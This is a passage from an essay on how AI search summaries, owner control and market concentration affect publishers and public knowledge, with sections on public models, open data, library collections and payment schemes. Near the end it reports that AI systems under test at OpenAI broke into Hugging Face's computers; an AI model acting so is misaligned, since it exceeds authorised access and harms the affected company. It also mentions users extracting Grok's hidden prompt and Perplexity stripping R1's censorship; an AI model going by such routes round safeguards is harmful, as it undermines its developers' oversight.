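Search engines and publishers used to have a rough bargain. Publishers let Google copy their pages into its index, and Google sent them readers they could show advertisements to. In May 2024 Google began putting AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the links in its search results. It later added AI Mode, which answers in a conversation. Both features draw on publishers' articles, but readers who are content with the summary don't visit the publisher's site. Farrell and colleagues warned that concentrated ownership would let the owners of models "skim the benefits of efficiency at the expense of others", much as the owners of Chicago's grain elevators did.

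*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen that followed about 1,000 users for two weeks, provides the best evidence that AI Overviews reduce visits to websites. The summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users reported no gain in satisfaction. The links inside the summaries don't make up for the loss. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analyzed a month of browsing by 900 American adults, found that people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews.

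Some sites lose more than others. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with their versions in other languages and found that search traffic to the English versions fell substantially relative to the others. It contrasted this with evidence that AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit, perhaps because Reddit has an unusual place among the summaries' sources.

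According to news industry figures, search traffic has dropped sharply but income has dropped much less. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google Search sent 40.2% fewer readers to publishers in the analytics firm Chartbeat's network than a year earlier. Total page views hardly changed, because more readers came directly or through links from friends. Chatbots supplied only 0.01% of page views. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) reports that search engines' share of page views fell from 21% to 12% in North America but rose from 41% to 46% in Africa, though Chartbeat may not have measured the same sites in both years.

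Other figures look worse for publishers but need more caution. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) charts a 30% fall in visits to the top American news sites, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But the presidential election may have raised traffic in the starting month. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, but this is a worst case from an interested party.

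Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, told a court that its members had 26% fewer unique visitors in 2025 than in 2023, and that their revenue fell by 5% in 2025. It was supporting the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Press Gazette's *AI content retrieval 'already eating away' at publisher businesses, court told* (2026). Google said in August 2025 that the total number of clicks it sends to websites was fairly stable.

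Revenue has held up better than search traffic, probably because of loyal readers. This may not last, since many people first find a publication through search.

### Licensing deals and the authors' settlement

Some developers pay for the text they use. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth about $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Google has made fewer such deals. *Les résumés IA de Google asphyxient les sites d'information* (Phonandroid) says the company pays about a hundred sites, and *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says it is testing other forms of payment. These arrangements favour organizations large enough to negotiate or sue, while a hobbyist who spent years answering questions on a forum gets nothing.

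In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to the largest payment to authors so far, $1.5 billion, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The settlement therefore compensates authors for how Anthropic got the books and doesn't give them a share of the revenue from its models. Other American courts may disagree, but if they follow this ruling, a developer could buy one copy of a book, train on it, and owe its author nothing more.

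### What an opt-out is worth

European regulators have treated the dispute mainly as a question of market power. Publishers could already keep Google from copying their pages, but only by disappearing from its search results. In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from the training of its models and from grounding, which means looking up pages to base an answer on (*Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026). Google may not rank a publisher lower for doing so, and must clearly credit the sources its summaries use. The CMA gave Google nine months to comply and said it might take further steps to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

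Being able to opt out of Google's search summaries gives most publishers little bargaining power on its own. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same event and 1,000 people search for it (the numbers are invented). Without a summary, 400 people click on a link, so each paper gets 40 readers. With a summary, 240 click, so each paper gets 24. If one paper opts out, Google can write the same summary from the other nine, and the paper still gets about 24. It would get 40 again only if nearly all the papers opted out together.

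A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position because Google can't get the story elsewhere. The CMA's rules let publishers opt out page by page, so a newspaper could withhold only its exclusives. In *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute objected that the draft rules did not address the underlying causes of Google's market power.

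The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google had broken competition rules by using publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI. The European Publishers Council filed a complaint in February 2026, arguing that smaller, regional and specialist publishers would be the first to close, according to Greatreporter's *European Publishers Council files formal antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews* (2026). Google announced an opt-out in June, and the Commission then asked publishers what they thought of it, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

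Five French publishing bodies joined the case on 29 October with evidence gathered since AI Overviews reached France in July. They have not published their complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its annual global revenue. Google said the Commission's investigation risked stifling innovation in a market "more competitive than ever" (quoted in Jeffrey, *EU probes Google for "illegally" scraping the web*). On 2 November Turkey's competition authority opened a similar investigation and ordered interim measures (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google's AI-generated summaries*).

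### How owners decide what a model says

A developer influences a model's answers by choosing the training text, deciding which answers to reward in post-training, and writing a system prompt. A system prompt consists of instructions that the developer adds to every conversation, usually without showing them to the user. Changing the training text or the post-training takes weeks and a lot of computing power, while anyone with access can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

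The best-documented cases of altered prompts involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which was so odd that thousands of people noticed within hours. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

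In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison and others found that when they asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians, its visible list of searches included one for Elon Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction to do this, and the published prompts did not explain it. He guessed that the model had connected the request for its opinion with the fact that Musk owns the company that built it. If he was right, an owner's views can influence a model's answers even when nobody has told the model to consider them.

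In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a wide range of people but had failed to exempt requests where this made no sense. Users discovered the problem because the pictures were obviously wrong, but the same degree of slant in a written answer would be harder to spot.

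In China, the state sets some of the limits on what models can say. Since August 2023, regulations have required AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to test a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions, which discourages developers from blocking every political subject.

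When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users found that its app would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Sometimes the app began an answer on a sensitive subject and then deleted it, which suggested a filter outside the model. But R1 is an open-weight model, so people could also run it on other computers without that filter. It still avoided many of the same subjects, so DeepSeek must have trained the model itself to avoid some of them. The American company Perplexity then identified about 300 subjects that China censors, trained R1 further to answer questions about them, and published the retrained model.

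Governments elsewhere use gentler means. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy language models only if they are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else, but few would want to maintain a separate model for the government, so the order may also affect the models the public uses.

All these cases came to light because somebody was clumsy or because the model's parameters were public. Slanting a model by choosing its training text would leave much less evidence. In June 2025 Musk said he planned to use Grok to rewrite all human knowledge, correcting errors and adding what was missing, and then to train a new model on the result. A model trained that way could give slanted answers without any instruction for users to find or refusals to make them suspicious. Outsiders could still compare its answers with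 those of other companies' models, if those had been trained on different text.

### How many people depend on how few companies

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Google said in July 2025 that its AI Overviews, the summaries shown in search results, reached more than two billion people a month. Most of those people saw the summaries by default when they used the search engine, without choosing to use a language model. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in Britain, so avoiding its summaries means giving up the search engine that nearly everyone there uses.

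The market for business customers is also concentrated. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these numbers. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. Here the sum is at least 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, well above the 1,800 at which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated. Three or four equally large companies sharing the whole market would produce about the same figure.

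Market share can understate dependence, because many products with different names use the same underlying model. A school, a bank and a newspaper might each buy a different assistant and all be affected when one developer changes its post-training. Market share can also overstate dependence, since a company that spends heavily on one model may be able to move its work to another within days.

### Whether a slanted assistant changes people's opinions

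A slanted model matters more if it changes what people believe. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that quietly favoured one side. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people without an assistant, and a survey afterwards showed that their opinions had shifted towards it too. Before the 2024 American election, another team had people talk with chatbots that openly argued for a candidate. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale.

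*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the researchers paid them to prepare.

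| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims in a conversation, true or not, and people could barely tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

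In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers who exchanged messages with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention.

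These results don't directly measure the danger of a slanted assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI to be as persuasive as possible in a single conversation. A company that wanted to influence its users discreetly would have to be much subtler, which would probably weaken the effect of each conversation. But people return to an assistant every day and often ask about subjects on which they have no opinion yet. Giving people a slightly slanted assistant for several months would show whether small effects add up or fade.

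Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could help small charities compete with rich ones if everybody could use it. Even then, the companies that supply the models would gain influence, because they could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

### What rivals, open weights and switching can do

Business customers have switched quickly so far. By Menlo's estimate, OpenAI's share of company spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Individual users can switch even more easily, since most chatbots have a free version, although they may lose their saved history and preferences. But people switch only when they notice something they dislike, so a chatbot is more likely to lose users over an obvious blunder, like Grok's in May 2025, than over a consistent omission. Competition could even encourage slant, if some users prefer a chatbot that agrees with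 them.

Regulators can make it easier for rivals to challenge Google. The EU now requires Google to give competing search engines and AI chatbots daily records of what people search for, at cost-based prices. Google had tried to remove more than 90% of the distinct queries from these records, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. Most of those queries are rare, and rivals need examples of rare queries to learn to answer them well.

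Open-weight models limit an owner's editorial power more directly, because users can keep a version that the developer can no longer change. Outsiders can also remove restrictions they object to, as Perplexity did with R1. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A model that far behind is good enough for most questions about history, health or politics. Open weights also make it easier for criminals to remove safeguards, which raises the separate question of whether to publish them.

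The protection that open-weight models offer depends on companies continuing to publish their best work, and many of the strongest of these models come from China. People who adopt them to avoid depending on American companies may get Chinese state censorship, unless someone finds and removes it. Most people lack the skill or hardware to do this themselves, so in practice they would rely on another company's version, though public institutions could also provide one.

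None of these counterweights does much for producers. A company that pays authors more than its rivals do has higher costs, so competition between developers can lower payments as well as raise them. It would raise them if producers could refuse permission and developers had to bid for their work. That is why publishers care so much about Google's position in search. While Google can use their articles without paying, its competitors have less reason to pay.

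### What differs from search engines and broadcasters

Search engines have long had editorial power. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, the European Commission found that Google Search ranks Google's own shopping, travel and hotel services more favourably than competitors' services. In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson found that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Broadcasters can also influence votes. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the arrival of Fox News on local cable systems raised the Republican share of the presidential vote in those towns by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000.

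A search engine shows several links, so users can see when sources disagree, while a chatbot usually gives one answer that may leave out the disagreement. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank sources by objective and non-discriminatory criteria in its AI features as well as in ordinary search. The rule covers which sources Google selects, but a summary can still misrepresent them.

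A television channel shows everyone the same programme, so critics can record it and complain to a regulator. A chatbot writes each answer privately for one person and can respond to that person's objections. Two users may get different accounts of the same event without finding out.

Chatbots are easier to check than newspaper editors in one respect. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times under a thousand different names and count the differences in its answers, which they can't do with an editor. But they would have to keep repeating the test, because a developer can change the system prompt at any time without telling anyone.

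## Public models, data commons and library-like institutions as remedies

Outsiders could check a chatbot more easily if its developer published how it was made, but companies have little reason to do so. Safeguards have usually arrived well after the technology, as peer review and libel law did after print and deposit insurance did after banks. Farrell and colleagues attribute such institutions to "concerted and sustained efforts" by people inside and outside the industries, and note that the safeguards had varying success and needed continual revision.

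American deposit insurance shows how long it can take to establish a remedy. Members of Congress introduced about 150 bills for it between 1886 and 1933. Eight states set up their own schemes between 1907 and 1917, and all of them had failed by 1930. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after roughly 9,000 banks had failed in four years. Most remedies for language models are now at the stage of those state schemes, in that they have been built but nobody knows yet whether they will last.

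Some of these remedies would increase the supply of new text written by people or help models cover rare material, while others would give people more models to choose from or change who controls the models.

### Switzerland's public model

Public AI means models, computing power or data that public or non-profit bodies provide, open to all and answerable to the public. One of the most ambitious examples is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Most developers of open-weight models publish only the parameters, but the Apertus team also released the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the training data, intermediate versions of the model and the system prompt for its chatbot (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues,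 *Apertus*, 2025).

The Apertus team took unusual care over permission. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but many sites started blocking AI crawlers only in 2023, after developers had already copied their pages. The team therefore applied sites' January 2025 preferences to older crawls as well. They also used a training method called Goldfish, which skips some tokens when scoring the model's predictions, to keep the model from memorizing passages word for word. This kept it from reciting even passages that appeared 128 times in its training data.

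Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the tokens in languages other than English. This directly addresses the long tail of languages, but training on some text in a language doesn't guarantee useful answers in it. Post-training covers only 149 languages, and the tests of culture, knowledge and following instructions cover 94, so it is unknown how well Apertus works in most of the others.

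Not counting failures and restarts, training the larger model took about 6 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the training would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released more than a year before Apertus. According to the Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind Apertus started with over 10 million GPU hours and has a grant of 20 million Swiss francs from the federal universities' governing body. Anthropic's settlement with authors was more than fifty times the size of that grant.

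*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Swissinfo, 2026) reports mixed results. People had downloaded the model more than four million times by September 2026, though Swissinfo cautions that downloads don't necessarily correspond to use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments and over a hundred derivative versions. Some early users had called the model "unusable". Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can interpret images, but Apertus remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming and mathematics.

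Officials in the canton of Ticino translate administrative documents with a version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model that a local company, Artificialy, adapted for them. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages and can't freely send them to a foreign company. The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) reports that journalists at the Basel news site Bajour run Apertus on their own computers to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

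The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city, but has not yet used the model in any client project. Its main complaint is that answers sometimes go beyond what the sources support. One wrong answer about Zurich's population arose partly because the search software failed to pick the latest figure. A public body that wants to replace a commercial chatbot therefore has to build or buy much more than a model, including reliable search software.

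Institutions outside Switzerland have also built public models. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center has built Salamandra, Sapienza University in Rome has built Minerva, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in the United States publishes the OLMo models along with their training data. Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted Apertus, among other models, to the languages of Southeast Asia. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that his team chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model.

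A public model can quickly become outdated if no successor follows. In an earlier project, the BigScience workshop, more than a thousand researchers released BLOOM in 2022. The model had 176 billion parameters, covered 46 natural languages and was trained on a French public supercomputer. The workshop ended and no successor of that size followed, so BLOOM soon fell far behind newer models. The Swiss team plans to release a successor to its own model, Apertus 2.0, in 2027.

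More public models should also mean more variety, but they are only partly independent of commercial models. The multilingual part of Apertus's training text comes from FineWeb-2, a filtered collection of web pages that any developer can use. If public and commercial models learn from much the same pages, they may share many gaps and mistakes. Researchers could measure this by checking how often Apertus and a commercial model give the same wrong answer.

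### Lending out public supercomputers

A government can also pay for computing time and let other people decide what to build. Alps, the machine that trained Apertus, has 10,752 GPUs. In the 2026 call for large projects, EPFL invited researchers to request more than 500,000 GPU hours each for a year. The call also offered help from the initiative's engineers and, in exceptional cases, up to 200,000 francs for staff and other costs. Half a million GPU hours is about a twelfth of what it took to train the larger Apertus model. At the same efficiency, that would be enough to train a model the size of the smaller Apertus on more than 10 trillion tokens.

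The United States launched a similar programme in January 2024, a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to government computers and to services donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The donations stretch a small budget, but they leave researchers partly dependent on companies whose products they may want to criticize.

The most immediate benefit of public computing would be better evidence, though it does nothing directly for writers or readers. The experiments on model collapse by Le and by Gerstgrasser and colleagues used language models with at most 125 million parameters. With half a million GPU hours, researchers could repeat them on models large enough for the results to matter. Companies have the machines to do this but little reason to publish a bad result.

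Apertus already takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public AI computing, and its community lead acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about this. A country with one large machine has to choose between using it to improve the national model and using it to support dozens of smaller projects, some of which might produce results that contradict the national model's output.

### Open collections of lawful text

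Small developers and universities can't afford licensing deals or lawsuits, so several groups have collected text that anyone may legally use. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. They accepted only public-domain works and works whose owners let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose.

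Checking the licences took a lot of manual work. People often repost copyrighted material under an open licence that they had no right to give, which Kandpal and colleagues call licence laundering. To avoid it, the team picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. They also searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages that carry a Creative Commons licence, then checked the 1,000 largest sites. Without that check, the dataset would have included pages where the licence covered only a photograph and the article was still under copyright.

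They trained two 7-billion-parameter models to test whether such text is good enough. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, beat earlier models of the same size and training budget on over half of the tests, and did particularly well on code and academic knowledge. It did worse on common-sense questions about everyday life. The collection contains few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport, because hardly anyone publishes those under an open licence. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens of other text, did better on most tests. The second model was trained on twice as many tokens as the first, but the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total.

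The Common Pile is almost entirely in English. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled *Common Corpus*, which has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, nine of which have at least 10 billion tokens each. They compared it with the 1,000 largest sites in the web collection FineWeb and found that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. They call this the open data paradox, because major sources of free text are hard to find online. Many of the documents are PDFs, and an ordinary crawler may collect the web page with a paper's abstract but miss the paper. Open collections can therefore supply information that web crawls miss, as well as make training lawful.

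The two teams disagree about how carefully licences must be checked. Langlais and colleagues found most of their scientific papers through OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. Kandpal and colleagues rejected that catalogue because it sometimes lists the wrong licence. They also report that small models trained on their collection did better than models trained on Common Corpus. But they ran this comparison themselves and used English tests, which puts Common Corpus at a disadvantage because it is multilingual.

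An open licence is also a weak form of consent. Someone who put a textbook online for anyone to use in 2010 was probably not thinking of language models. Kandpal and colleagues admit this and call their work a first step. They cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars, but they pay nobody for the text in their own collection. They also left out text that they knew a language model had generated, because its legal status is unclear. Leaving it out reduced the risk of model collapse as well.

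### Libraries as stewards of data

A library can do more than release its books, because it has records of where they came from and plans to still be operating in fifty years. In December 2024, the Library Innovation Lab (2024) at Harvard Law School announced the Institutional Data Initiative, which helps libraries and government agencies turn their collections into data. Its first release, *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025), contains 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, or about 242 billion tokens.

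Google had scanned the books under an agreement that began in 2006. To get the files back, Harvard's researchers had to request most of the volumes through Google's system, where queues and download limits added at least 15 days. The delay was minor and Google was cooperating, but a library that relies on a company to digitize its books may not always get that cooperation.

English makes up 44% of the text, German 17% and French 14%. In all, 230 languages have more than a million tokens each, which is very little for a widely spoken language but could be valuable for a small one. At least 60% of the volumes in the full collection date from between 1820 and 1920. They can't supply recent facts, and many describe colonized peoples in the words of the colonizers. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users about this. If a model learned about Igbo funerals from a Victorian missionary's memoir, many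 Igbo people might consider that worse than the model knowing nothing about them.

Libraries hold much more than they have scanned. WBHM's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive using AI* reports that a worker at the library scans 300 to 400 pages an hour, feeding in each item by hand. At that speed, scanning another million volumes of 350 pages would take about a million hours, or 500 people working full time for a year. Better language models would not remove most of that labour.

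AI can help libraries extract text from scanned pages. In September 2026 the Boston Public Library and the Harvard initiative released text from Massachusetts newspapers published between 1795 and 1930, some of them in Yiddish, Swedish, German and French. The older software read whole pages at once and often mixed up the columns. In a funeral notice from 1910, it turned the surname Prevost into "a eyo" and scattered the clergyman's name across the lines. The new method divides each page into articles, advertisements and notices, then reads each one separately. *Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026) reports totals of 1,473,635 scans, 83 million segments and over 16 billion tokens.

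The library's own readers should benefit too. Once the new text is in its catalogue, someone looking for a relative's death notice won't have to read through whole issues. Other archives can adapt the software and run it on a single powerful workstation. They should still keep the scans, because a language model may replace a smudged name with a more common one, and later models trained on that text would learn the mistake.

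Users of Harvard's first release had to accept a non-commercial licence and give their contact details, and Cargnelutti and colleagues held back the page images. They hoped that a little friction would help build a community around the books. These conditions make the collection more like a data commons, in which users accept rules in return for access. The non-commercial licence would also keep the collection out of the Common Pile, which excludes material with such licences.

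### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Some communities want stricter rules than a library would set. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has decades of recordings of native speakers. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It used these recordings to build a program that transcribes Māori speech, and later reported 92% accuracy. The government supported the wider project with about 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years.

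Te Hiku licenses the recordings on the principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and doesn't claim to own them. The licence allows uses that benefit Māori. The broadcaster has refused to sell the data to foreign companies. Its leaders compare the data to land, which Māori lost to settlers and in some cases had to buy back.

This approach helps with nearly everything the open collections leave out. People recorded new speech because they trusted the organization that asked for it, and elderly speakers' knowledge became part of a digital collection that their community controls. It can also work on a small budget, because a speech recognizer for one language needs far less computing power than a general chatbot.

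A community that controls its own recordings doesn't control copies elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognizer it released in 2022, on data that included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori, which it had collected from the internet. Te Hiku's researchers objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission. If a community refuses to share good data, a company may also build a worse tool from poorer data, and the community's own young people may use it. Guardianship works best when the community can offer a better product or when its refusal has some legal force.

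### Paying for what models use

Collecting existing text doesn't determine who will write more of it. Wikipedia is a good test case for payment because anyone can copy its articles for free if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. AI companies copy them constantly. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, said that automated programs made up 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic to serve, because they request obscure pages that its servers don't keep ready.

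The Wikimedia Foundation can't charge for the articles, so it sells companies fast access to well-organized copies of Wikipedia through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Google became a customer in 2022, and the foundation has since added Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The service brought in about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, less than 2% of the foundation's income. The money helps pay for servers, but it doesn't reward the volunteers who write the articles or bring back lost readers.

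Other schemes are meant to set terms for the whole web. In June 2025 Creative Commons, which writes the best-known open licences, proposed "signals" that would let the holder of a collection ask for credit, a contribution or openness in return when the collection is used in AI. In September 2025 a group that included Reddit and Yahoo launched Really Simple Licensing, which adds payment terms to a site's robots.txt file. Both depend on developers choosing to cooperate, or on courts and network companies making it hard for them to refuse.

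Dividing money by the amount of text would do little for authors. If a developer paid $1 billion a year for 15 trillion tokens of training text, the author of an average Harvard volume, which has about 230,000 tokens, would get around $15 a year. That is too little to motivate writing a book, and the scheme would also pay people for filling websites with long, worthless pages.

Libraries have a better precedent. Since the 1980s the British government has paid authors a small fee each time a public library lends one of their books, up to £6,600 a year each. The limit leaves more money for less popular writers. To pay by use in the same way, language model developers would have to trace each answer to the documents behind it. That is easy when a chatbot looks up a web page and much harder when it relies on what it learned in training, and Kandpal and colleagues describe it as an active area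 of research.

A levy on AI companies could avoid the tracing problem by paying directly for new work, such as local reporting, field recordings or checking encyclopedia entries. It would address the shortage that Le and Acemoglu and colleagues describe by rewarding people for finding things out, without requiring a regulator to make AI advice less accurate. Somebody would have to choose the recipients, and publishers with good lobbyists would probably have an advantage.

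### Money, free riders, states and users

Public budgets are tiny compared with those of the leading companies, and public models are weaker as a result. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at its release. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, replies that it isn't "about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is a reasonable position for tasks like translating permits. But a public model also competes with the best open-weight models, which are free and only months behind the leaders. An office that cares about quality and privacy can run one on its own computers. Apertus is better only for someone who needs to know what went into the model, or who objects to training on text whose owners had opted out.

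Open data may help the largest companies most, because they can combine library books with private data that nobody else, including universities, has. Microsoft and OpenAI support Harvard's initiative with "unrestricted gifts" (Fortune, 2025). A Microsoft lawyer told Fortune's reporter that libraries have cultural, historical and language data missing from recent online commentary. Microsoft (2024) says in *Supporting new Open Data initiatives* that it wants every organization to have access to data.

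Still, the books make a bigger proportional difference to developers with less data. Harvard's 242 billion tokens would enlarge Common Corpus by up to 12%, but would add less than 1% to the 36 trillion tokens behind Qwen3. If leading companies' models also get better at Yiddish, their users benefit too. The objection is strongest where a community has borne the cost of collecting the data and a company then sells the result back to it. Te Hiku's licence is meant to prevent this, and a library could similarly ask large commercial users to pay or to publish their improvements.

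A state can also be a gatekeeper, as China's rules on chatbots show. A government that funds a national model could get a cautious account of its own history without issuing an order, because the people who run the project will want their funding renewed. The Apertus team published a charter of the values that guide the model's answers on controversial subjects, so critics can at least dispute the charter. The model's licence also lets anyone keep and alter a copy, including people whose purposes the team would dislike. Publishing everything doesn't remove bias, though, and Swissinfo has found some in Apertus. Funding a model through universities or from several countries would reduce any single minister's influence.

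Finally, people may not use a public model. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (Public AI, 2026) describes a website where anyone can talk to Apertus, but most people already have a chatbot they like better. A public model with few users adds little variety. In the example of the thousand voters, if 99% copied one popular model and 1% copied a public one, the majority would still be wrong whenever the popular model was. Public bodies can put their models where people already go, such as libraries, schools and government websites. They can also use them for work that citizens never see, which protects personal data and keeps a skilled team employed but doesn't change what most people read.

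The table compares the six remedies. The first four mainly make better use of existing computers and text, while the last two, community projects and payments, can also give people a reason to produce something new.

| Remedy | What it could fix | What it can't fix | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public models | Dependence on a few companies; neglect of small languages | A shortage of new writing; people's preference for stronger chatbots | At least 70 deployments of Apertus, mostly specialized; weak in code and mathematics |
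| Public computing | The lack of independent models and large experiments | The small audience for what researchers build | Apertus exists because of it; effects on the public unmeasured |
| Open text collections | Legal risk for small developers; documents that crawlers miss | Gaps in everyday and recent text; unpaid authors | Small models that match older ones with the same training budget |
| Library data | Loss of old and local material | Recent facts; knowledge that nobody wrote down | Nearly a million books and 1.47 million newspaper pages; benefit to models not yet shown |
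| Community-governed data | Missing speech and local knowledge; outside control | Copying from other sources | A Māori speech recognizer with a reported accuracy of 92% |
| Payment and reciprocity | The lack of reward for producers | Declining readership; refusal by developers, unless the law compels them | Small sums for Wikipedia; no sign yet that payments lead to more writing |

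## Whether being a cultural technology rules out acting as an agent

Public models and library data can make up for some of what commercial models leave out, but they don't protect against a model that breaks into computers. In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. People who regard language models as cultural technologies have proposed few remedies for this kind of harm, because they think fear of AI systems with their own goals is a distraction. They rarely state the full argument for that view.

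### The argument in steps

Pieced together from several essays, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers build language models from text and ratings that people produced.
2. A system with this origin only passes on and reorganizes what other people have made or learned.
3. A system that only passes on and reorganizes information is not an agent.
4. Only agents pose the dangers of agents, such as the pursuit of goals that nobody authorized.
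5. Language models therefore don't pose those dangers.

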